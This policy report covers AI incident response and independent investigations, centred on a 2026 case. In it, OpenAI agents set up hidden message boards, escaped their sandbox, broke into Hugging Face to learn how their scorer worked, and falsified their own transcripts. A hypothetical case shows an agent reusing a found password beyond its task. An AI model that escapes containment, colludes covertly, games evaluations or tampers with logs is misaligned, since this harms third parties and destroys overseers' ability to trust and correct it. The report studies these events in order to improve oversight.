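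Full access to records may not reveal the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had every record but offered only a hypothesis, that several training changes which looked beneficial individually had combined badly. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) gives two general reasons why causes are hard to identify. AI failures depend heavily on the context in which people use the system, and the system's observable behaviour is a poor guide to the underlying cause.

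Investigators of a control incident may have to examine how the model was trained. In July 2026 METR proposed a way to do this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough method is ablation, in which the developer removes part of the training data and repeats the training to see how that data influenced the behaviour. This would be enormously expensive for a frontier model, so developers would probably use smaller models or repeat only a single stage of training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts. Investigators will probably produce a list of contributing causes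 with the evidence for each, and some causes will remain uncertain.

### Containment options

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarises a 2024 guide from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, the guide says that every system needs a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for what to do with the system in the meantime. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance when to watch a suspicious system and when to interrupt it, and that they write procedures for reproducing incidents and maintaining the chain of custody.

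The basic menu of options is older. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed five classes of measures for a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in;
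- restrictions on uses, such as cutting off the model's access to tools or prohibiting high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from withdrawing a model from the market to destroying it.

The paper's misuse example shows how a developer might combine a prompt limit with an approved customer list. A company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people then use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. After learning of the problem from journalists, the company restores the earlier limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on the approved list, such as emergency services. It lifts the restriction months later, after identifying the culprits.

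O'Brien and colleagues recommended partial measures partly because a full shutdown becomes harder as more customers depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. The paper therefore recommends that developers agree on fallback systems with critical customers and write the right to restrict service into their contracts. It does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot take those back.

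The Coalition for Secure AI's framework adds containment steps for each type of system. It suggests stricter checks on inputs and outputs for a simple chatbot, quarantining the suspect source for a system that looks up documents, and disabling tools and reducing permissions for an agent. These steps are more useful to a responder at a customer's site, who may control the tools and documents but has no control over the model. In his abstract for the NIST workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent partway through a task, returning to an earlier model, and isolating a knowledge base that other systems depend on.

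The Japan AI Safety Institute explains why companies sometimes shut down more than they need to. It rates a system on whether staff can observe its behaviour and whether they can control it. Staff who can stop a system but cannot see what went wrong tend to stop all of it. Better logs would therefore help staff avoid unnecessary shutdowns, as well as helping the investigation.

All six sample playbooks in the coalition's framework, which are step-by-step instructions for responders, concern attacks such as poisoned training data or stolen cloud credentials. The framework also lists "rogue agentic AI" as an incident type, but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". In-Q-Tel's earlier review of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found no attacker in 95 per cent of them. That sample came from the media and predates modern agents, but it suggests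 that playbooks that cover only attacks leave out many incidents. Raunak and Cihon planned separate NIST guidance for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction, and the US agencies' guidance of October 2026 addresses control incidents directly.

The 2023 menu is also an imperfect fit for control incidents, because most of its measures are meant for models with outside users. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so there were no customers to block. The useful measures in such a case are stopping the runs, cutting network access and cancelling every password or key the agents could have used. Some of those passwords and keys belong to other people. The Decoder reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms, and switching off the model does not cancel them.

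The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective areas of AI security work. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, but playbooks are cheap enough that the ranking is believable.

### Checks before resuming

Before restarting the system, investigators and engineers test whether the repair works. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack, running wider adversarial tests, restoring service in phases and monitoring the system more closely than usual, with approval from senior managers at important stages. The tests should include variations on the incident, because a patch may block one wording but not another. Mayer Brown notes that, unlike with an ordinary security flaw, fixing the cause of a prompt injection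 does not necessarily prevent future ones.

Tests of a repair can only put an upper bound on how often the incident will recur. As with re-runs, *n* clean tests give about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*, or 1 per cent after 300 tests. That may be good enough for an assistant that drafts letters. But a developer that launches 10,000 agents at a time would expect ten incidents per launch even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and would need about 3,000 clean tests to show that the rate was lower. Whoever approves the restart should see that upper bound, along with the limits on what the agents can reach if the repair fails.

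### A hypothetical misuse case

Suppose a freight company finds an intruder in its network. Its forensic firm recovers scripts from two servers and sees that the intruder's machine was in constant contact with a frontier developer's service. The developer finds an account whose sessions match the times of that contact, and payment details link it to eleven other accounts. The account holder had told an agent to break into the freight company. In one session, the agent then used a password it found in the company's network to enter the system of a customs broker, which nobody had mentioned.

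| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Copy the freight company's disks and logs, and trace what the intruder took | Cyber forensics firm |
| Analyse the scripts and look for the same signs at the customs broker | Cyber forensics firm |
| Separate the account holder's orders from the agent's own choices | AI specialists, with the full session records |
| Re-run the session from the point before the agent turned to the broker | AI specialists, with access to the exact model version |
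| Test which similar requests the safeguards refuse | AI specialists |
| Search all customers' accounts for related activity and suspend them | Developer only |
| Search the training records, and change the model or its filters | Developer only |

The forensic firm and the developer need information from each other. The firm supplies exact times, which help the developer find the account quickly. The developer then reads the session and can tell the firm to look at the broker. If they have to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before sharing this information, the broker remains exposed during the negotiation.

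The AI specialists then re-run the critical session. If the agent enters the broker's system in 15 runs out of 50, but in none when the prompt tells it to stay inside the freight company's network, the lack of that instruction contributed to the second break-in. That break-in may count as a control incident inside a misuse incident, because the account holder never named the broker. A forensic firm working alone would probably have recorded both break-ins as the work of one intruder.

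Much of the work in this case is conventional, and a good cyber retainer would cover it. The specialist tasks require people who can design repeated trials and read model transcripts critically. Few of these people, or of the developer's own experts, will have worked on an incident before. Saul points out that recovery depends on machine-learning engineers and data scientists who may never have taken part in incident response, and recommends including them in exercises.

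Which tasks are reserved for the developer depends more on access than on skill. Outsiders could design a search of the training records and have the developer's staff run it, or run it themselves on the developer's machines. Suspending accounts and changing the model should stay with the developer, because someone has to be responsible for the service.

### Are outsiders too slow, or too dangerous?

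Outside responders may arrive too late to help contain an incident, but they can still help find its root cause. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, roughly five a minute, in its forensic analysis of one incident. At that speed, the developer's staff and automatic controls have to handle the first hour of containment. But insiders can be slow too. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. When a root-cause investigation lasts weeks, an outsider who needs two days to travel can still contribute, but a month of negotiation over what the outsider may see would take too long.

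The security objection is stronger, because an outsider with access to the weights could leak them or be hacked. The transcripts are sensitive too, since they may contain customers' private data or working instructions for an attack. An outsider who uses another company's AI model to summarize the transcripts discloses them to that company.

Working on the developer's premises removes some of this risk, because the evidence never leaves. METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face inquiry, and according to METR (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the company's monitoring. Ezell and his colleagues propose on-site programmes like these, and special interfaces that let an investigator examine a model in depth with the developer's technical support.

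The developer can also limit access to what each task requires. Redacted logs may be enough for a forensic firm tracing stolen files. An AI specialist needs full transcripts and the ability to query the exact model, but does not need a copy of it. For a serious control incident, the next level of access could add the agent software and searches of the training records. The last level could allow direct study of the model's internal workings, on the developer's machines and under supervision. Very few outsiders would ever have access to the weights. The parties have to agree on the levels, and on who can approve a move from one to the next, before an incident, because a developer under pressure will be inclined to refuse everything.

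Background checks also take time. *AI Security Priorities* calls for personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and a developer cannot do this properly on the night of an incident. The developer has to vet specific people, but under a typical retainer the firm promises only to send somebody. The contract should therefore name several vetted investigators, since the one the developer knows best may be busy with another client.

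## Independent investigators and their terms of access

In July 2026 OpenAI had to find independent investigators and agree on their terms of access after its agents had already broken into another company. OpenAI and the investigators both published details of the arrangement, so readers can see which terms mattered and which of those they could have settled earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

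OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, in sealed environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run began on 12 May to leave one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. Two weeks later, one agent used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of the notes and the internet access in late May. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), another team found related evidence on 27 June. But the managers who handled the server's failure on 4 July did not know that agents were using it to exchange notes. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

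By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 21 July it announced that it was responsible.

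Both companies had outside help by then or soon afterwards. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had worked with outside advisers since the early days of its response. It said one of them, the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its understanding of what the models had done in the two companies' networks and to third parties. A safety committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The Decoder identifies the agency as the FBI, which declined to comment for Combs's (2026) *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

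These firms were outside responders. Neither company had yet engaged anyone to explain the agents' behaviour to the public.

### Six days on site

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to do that. The three organisations agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work that evening. METR does not take payment from developers for such assessments, but it accepted free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the records. It estimates that the researchers used about $400,000 worth.

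OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the first message board in May and the six days after 13 July, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster.

Within those dates, the researchers were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The two sides agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs. The researchers also would not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this was not a root-cause investigation.

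OpenAI and the researchers had planned a two-day visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received the full record of the board, which had some 1.2 million entries. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. On that visit, they traced a sample of messages to their senders and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of it.

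For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. METR estimated that the final collection covered just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not query the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

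### What the investigators found

METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. The investigators found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had reached by the wrong route. A developer that responded to the July explanation by securing its answer keys would therefore have left the main motive in place.

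The extra visits added detail and changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In a post that Jackson and Ford quote, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened and what the agents were after "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public report would probably have been thinner and less accurate about the agents' motive.

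### The redaction terms and the criticism

The researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their engagement. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the investigators' reputations depend on it being true. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

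METR's staff knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they wrote that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They point to the team of three, the restricted dates, the fuller data that arrived late and the heavy use of OpenAI's own model to read it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

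OpenAI had practical reasons for some of the limits. On 3 August the researchers offered it a choice between assembling a broader set of records and publishing sooner with a clear statement of what was missing. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantial additional time. When the second draft again described the gaps, OpenAI collected most of what the researchers wanted. It would have had little reason to do this if it only wanted a favourable report. METR praised the staff's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

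The exclusions are harder to defend than the delays. OpenAI reports that cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and it suspects that training agents to work together led to the communication. These are the most useful claims in its account for preventing another incident. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them.

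### What a prior agreement could have changed

If OpenAI had signed an agreement with its investigators in, say, spring 2026, only some of these problems would have disappeared.

| Term | What a prior agreement could have settled | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Access within a day or two of 20 July, instead of nine days | OpenAI's failure to recognise its own agents before 20 July |
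| People | Several vetted investigators, with substitutes | How few people are qualified |
| Time on site | Access until the investigators have answered the questions | The investigators' other commitments |
| Dates in scope | A rule for finding the first and last relevant day | The dates themselves |
| Questions | Causes in training and failed safeguards, included by default | Whether the evidence would yield an answer |
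| Records | Searches that the investigators write and staff run, and a time for every action | Activity that the agents' software lost before anyone copied it |
| Model | A locked-down copy for supervised tests | Whether the tests would be safe |
| Redaction | Permitted reasons, a deadline and an outside referee | Honest disagreement about what is a trade secret |

The agreement on records would probably have saved the most time. OpenAI collected the full contents of the message board on 20 July, so before the investigators arrived it could in principle have run its simple search for the agents that had used the board. Instead, the investigators received the results on their third visit, more than two weeks after they started. A standing arrangement could have included a rehearsal in which the developer's staff exported every transcript from an ordinary test and an outsider checked a sample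 for gaps.

A clause limited to the two weeks before and after the break-in would have covered the attack on OpenAI's research cluster but missed the message board in May. A better clause would run from the earliest related activity the investigators can find until the developer has contained the agents.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was sensible containment, but it prevented investigators from re-running the agents to see how often they misbehaved. With a prior agreement, OpenAI could have prepared an isolated machine for such tests. It might still have reasonably decided that nobody should run this model until engineers had fixed the flaws that let it out.

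Because METR refuses payment, the contract could not be an ordinary retainer. Someone else would have to pay for the investigators' reserved time, or the investigators would have to promise it for free. An unpaid investigator would also have little practical way to enforce the agreement if the developer backed out during a crisis. The parties could therefore give the investigators an explicit right to announce that the developer had refused access or ended the inquiry early.

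OpenAI says it is strengthening its response plan with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. The incident response changes described in its August post do not include a standing agreement with independent investigators.

### Who pays, who chooses and who reads the report

An investigation can be biased even if every investigator is honest. The party paying for it can take the next commission elsewhere. Control over the other terms allows a party to choose investigators with a reputation for leniency, leave embarrassing questions out of the scope, or withhold the report from the people it would help. METR's policy on payment removed only the financial influence. OpenAI still chose the investigators, had the final say on the scope and could redact the report.

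Two older systems divide these powers differently. In the payment card industry, a council founded by the card companies maintains a list of approved forensic investigators. When criminals appear to have stolen card data from a shop or hotel chain, the card companies or the business's bank can require the business to hire a firm from the list. The business chooses and pays the firm, but the industry's rules determine what the firm must examine and how it reports. The report goes to the bank and the card companies as well as to the business. The rules also bar a firm from investigating a business whose card security it has assessed.

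The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes and serious accidents in other forms of transport. It is an independent federal agency with its own budget from Congress and the power to issue subpoenas. It decides what to examine, publishes its findings on the probable cause, and makes safety recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order changes.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Payment card investigator | Transportation board |
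|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The investigators' organisations, with free model use from OpenAI | The breached business | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the investigator | OpenAI | The breached business, from an approved list | The board |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and the investigators, with dates from OpenAI | The card industry's rules | The board, under its statute |
| Who reads the report | The public, after redactions | The business, its bank and the card companies | The public |

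The card model would be quicker to copy because it needs no new agency. It works because the card companies have power over businesses, which risk losing the ability to take cards if they refuse an investigation. Nobody has comparable power over a frontier developer, except perhaps a government or a very large cloud provider or insurer. The Frontier Model Forum could publish a list of approved investigators, but its members would then be approving their own investigators. Card investigators also report to a small group of companies with money at stake, so their reports may never reach cardholders or other businesses with the same weakness.

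The transportation board deals better with the shortage of expertise, which is the usual reason for letting a developer investigate itself. Its investigators do not know every aircraft part, so the board lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as parties and contribute engineers. The engineers help establish the facts but do not take part in the board's analysis, and the board does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives. The board also controls what the parties may disclose. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company shared non-public details with reporters. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could disclose.

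Aviation has advantages that a new AI board would lack. People notice a crash, and aircraft carry standard recorders that the aviation board can take away. A control incident inside a laboratory may go unnoticed, and the developer's staff decide what to log. The aviation board is also separate from the regulator, which may make people in the industry more willing to talk to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, lists that separation among the design choices for an AI reporting system.

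### Investigators with other interests

METR also evaluates the companies it might investigate. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The assessment ended about two months before agents at OpenAI set up their first message board. An investigator who asked why nobody foresaw the incident might therefore have to ask whether METR's own assessment missed something. METR would also need the same companies' cooperation for its next report.

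flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post about a forensics job at METR, compares the organisation in its title to a Boeing lobbyist wearing a transportation board badge. This is unfair, since METR took no fee and published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. But an organisation does not have to be corrupt to be dependent, and METR acknowledged the effect on its own drafting.

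Excluding everyone who has evaluated a developer's models would remove many of the people who can interpret the evidence. A narrower rule would bar an organisation from leading an investigation into a model or safeguard it had assessed in, for example, the previous two years, but would let its staff advise. The lead investigators could come from another evaluator, a university or a government institute. For this to work, developers would need agreements with at least two organisations. Every report should disclose past assessments, free services and any access the investigators hope to keep.

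Security firms can have a more direct conflict of interest. Google, which develops frontier models, bought Mandiant, one of the best-known incident response firms, in 2022. If OpenAI hired Mandiant after a control incident, a competitor's employees could see OpenAI's transcripts and details of its research systems. If Google used Mandiant to investigate a Google agent, the investigators would be Google's own employees.

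The conflict is easiest to miss when the client is the victim. A hospital with a Mandiant retainer might call the firm about an intruder that turns out to be an agent running on a Google model. Mandiant would then be collecting evidence that the hospital could use against Google, Mandiant's parent company. The hospital would not know about the conflict on the first day, since identifying the model is part of the investigation. Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models and offer incident response, so their customers could face the same problem. A contract can require the firm to disclose the connection and hand over the evidence as soon as its parent's model is suspected, but the client needs a second firm ready to take over the evidence.

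A similar difficulty arises when investigators use the model under investigation to analyse the evidence. METR and Redwood relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Independent investigators could avoid this dependence by using open-source models, as Hugging Face did for its own forensic work, though the available ones may be less capable.

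### Proposals for mandatory investigations

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries when METR called for root-cause investigations in July. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to avoid detection, and 25 of the cases involve both. The catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed and recorded, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. It does show that the Hugging Face incident belongs to a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms prevented the investigators from exploring.

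The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would ask whether an agent might have done worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR had published its questions before it went to OpenAI, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely match them. The published list was a modest standing arrangement, and it probably shortened the negotiations. But OpenAI was free to leave out the questions about patterns, worse outcomes and training.

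The research organisation GovAI has proposed limiting some of that freedom. In September 2026, its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that law-makers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommended better ways to identify whose agent is responsible, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan repairs, regulators would check them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. OpenAI notified European authorities about the incident, but GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

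GovAI is right to include near misses. If the law had required an outsider to investigate the message board in May, that person might have understood its significance before the agents attacked anyone. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

It is hard to define which incidents are serious enough to require an investigation, and a developer that decides for itself can avoid one by understating what happened. Simple triggers that do not depend on the cause would help, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission or altering the records of its own actions. A law with such triggers and a deadline of a few days for appointing an investigator would also give developers a strong reason to arrange investigators in advance, because they would not have time to vet them after an incident.

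Others would rely more on public bodies or on publication. Common Dreams reports that two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, want a deeper probe of the incident and a federal agency to investigate AI companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to be legally required to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication would let anyone check a company's account, but somebody would have to remove the sensitive material first.

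Congress already has the power to investigate. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief, advises the government to evaluate systemic failures, with meaningful regulation as the goal. A congressional inquiry suits that purpose because it can compare companies, whereas an investigator working under one developer's terms cannot tell whether two companies made the same mistake. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems.

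Congress had made limited use of its powers by the end of September. In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic with questions about monitoring and safety protocols, but companies do not have to answer such letters. A Senate subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, told the hearing Altman had declined to appear. Even with subpoenas, a committee would need technical staff to read the transcripts, and it might borrow those staff from the same few organisations that developers invite.

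### Objections

There may not be enough investigators for a mandatory system. METR and Redwood spent 18 researcher-days on OpenAI's premises, besides the writing and analysis they did elsewhere, and still delegated most of the reading to AI. If several developers had serious incidents in one month, they would want the same people. Lawmakers could begin with a high threshold and pay for training, but the first investigations would be slow or shallow. An independent body would also have to cover the $400,000 of model use if it stopped accepting gifts from the companies it investigates.

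A second worry is that investigations may be too slow. The transportation board often takes a year or more to determine a probable cause, and by then a frontier developer may have replaced the model twice. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month. A similar schedule is realistic for AI, since METR and Redwood took four weeks from agreement to publication, and investigators could continue working on causes afterwards. A government would need a separate power to make the developer delay its next model until investigators had reported.

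Developers can also object that mandatory access would make their staff less helpful. OpenAI volunteered interviews, more records and two extra visits, while a company under orders might provide only what the law requires. This is a serious drawback, and METR's concern about discouraging future invitations suggests that its staff take it seriously too. But a voluntary system gives investigators no access when a developer decides not to invite anyone, which is most likely when the findings would be worst. A law could set a minimum for records, interviews and scope and leave developers free to offer more.

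Fear of being sued may do more than fear of a regulator to keep staff from speaking openly to investigators, because an engineer who expects an interview to be quoted in court has good reason to say less. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At the Senate hearing the next day, Hawley argued for making developers liable for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it".

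Under US law, parties to a civil suit for damages over a transport accident cannot use the transportation board's report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. Victims can still prove their case from the facts, and the board can state its view of the cause without deciding who pays. METR and OpenAI could not create that protection by contract, because an agreement between them would not bind Hugging Face or a court.

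## Outside lawyers and the secrecy of findings

A company that suspects a break-in often calls a lawyer before it calls a forensic firm. This lawyer, known as breach counsel or a breach coach, directs the response and often hires the other outside firms. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites industry figures showing that lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018 and that outside counsel directed 49 per cent of CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, but a frontier developer has good reason to expect one, and that expectation affects what its investigators write down.

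### What breach counsel does

Counsel's first job is to stop the company from destroying evidence. They tell staff to suspend routine deletion, which at an AI developer should cover agents' transcripts and old system prompts as well as email. Outsiders may also demand that the company preserve evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

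The outside lawyer then hires the forensic firm, usually through a contract that the company also signs. The lawyer defines what the firm will examine and joins any call about its findings. Meanwhile, the lawyer works out which laws and customer contracts require the company to report the incident, and by when.

Counsel also speaks to the police and regulators, often by telephone to avoid creating documents. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that the FBI was comfortable with this. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because clients had other business with it, while many thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were not worth answering. A frontier developer would be unwise to ignore FTC requests, since Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the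 FTC was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

Developers may struggle to find a suitable lawyer through an insurer. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms held 38 per cent of the listings on insurers' panels. Some panel firms handle thousands of incidents a year with a standard procedure, which is efficient when customer records are stolen but may not suit a control incident. Choosing a lawyer early lets the developer's engineers explain how its agents work before the lawyer has to decide what investigators should look for.

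### What the law protects

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Two legal protections limit it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to communications with a forensic firm whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An opponent can overcome this second protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship.

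Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an engineer emails counsel to ask whether an AI agent broke the law by entering another company's server, the email is probably privileged, but the server's log is not, and opposing lawyers can still question the engineer about what happened.

Forensic reports are hard to classify as legal or business documents because a company needs them both to repair its systems and to defend itself legally. For attorney-client privilege, many courts ask whether the report's predominant purpose was legal advice. For work-product protection, they often ask whether the company would have produced a similar document without expecting a lawsuit. Judges look at who hired, supervised and paid the forensic firm, what the firm agreed to do, and who read the report. A company can also lose protection by sharing a document, and courts disagree about whether giving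 it to a regulator lets opponents in private lawsuits obtain it too.

Other countries have different rules. English law protects documents whose dominant purpose is litigation, and the European Commission does not recognise privilege for a company's in-house lawyers in competition cases. Woods and colleagues heard anecdotally that lawyers are less central to incident response outside the United States. If an incident has victims in several countries, the developer may be able to withhold a report in one but have to disclose it in another.

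### Target, Capital One and Clark Hill

The retailer Target ran two investigations after criminals stole card data from it in 2013. The card industry's rules required one, and Target accepted that its opponents could see the results. Target's lawyers supervised the other to help them advise the company. In 2015 a federal court held that the lawyers' investigation was protected from disclosure.

The bank Capital One lost the same argument in 2020, after a thief took the personal data of about 100 million customers in 2019. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired Mandiant under a three-party agreement. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, but when customers sued, the court ordered Capital One to hand it over.

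The bank's existing retainer was one of the main reasons for the court's decision. Capital One had hired Mandiant for incident response in 2015, and their agreement after the breach covered virtually identical services, now under the lawyers' direction. The retainer was evidence that the bank had planned to commission this kind of work whether or not anyone sued. Capital One also initially paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses, and it gave the report to its board and dozens of technical employees. The court concluded that the bank had not shown the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

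Clark Hill, a law firm on five insurers' panels, lost a similar dispute in 2021 after a breach of its own systems. A former client sued, and the firm tried to withhold a forensic report that it had shared with its IT staff and the FBI. The report recommended security improvements, and the court decided that Clark Hill had really wanted cybersecurity expertise and had involved its lawyers to shield the material. Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, as Target did, but the court saw no sign that the other investigation had produced its own findings.

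A retainer does not always defeat the claim. Mandiant had also worked for the credit bureau Experian before a breach there, and in 2017 a court protected its later report because it considered the two jobs separate. The contrast with Capital One makes the outcome hard to predict. Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response* advises companies to choose counsel and a forensic firm before an incident, then engage the firm through a three-party agreement. This is sensible advice on preparation, but Capital One lost its claim despite having that kind of agreement.

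### Running two investigations

A two-track investigation lets a company keep its retainer. The retained firm contains the incident, finds the cause and writes a report that everyone expects opponents to read. A second team, with its own contract and budget, answers counsel's questions about possible claims and reports only to counsel. The Capital One court suggested that companies could use different firms, scopes of work or teams.

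None of the lawyers interviewed for the two 2023 studies endorsed running two investigations as a way to protect confidentiality. They considered it too expensive, and one said that people had misread the Target case. Target ran two investigations because the card industry had already forced it to run one that it would have to disclose.

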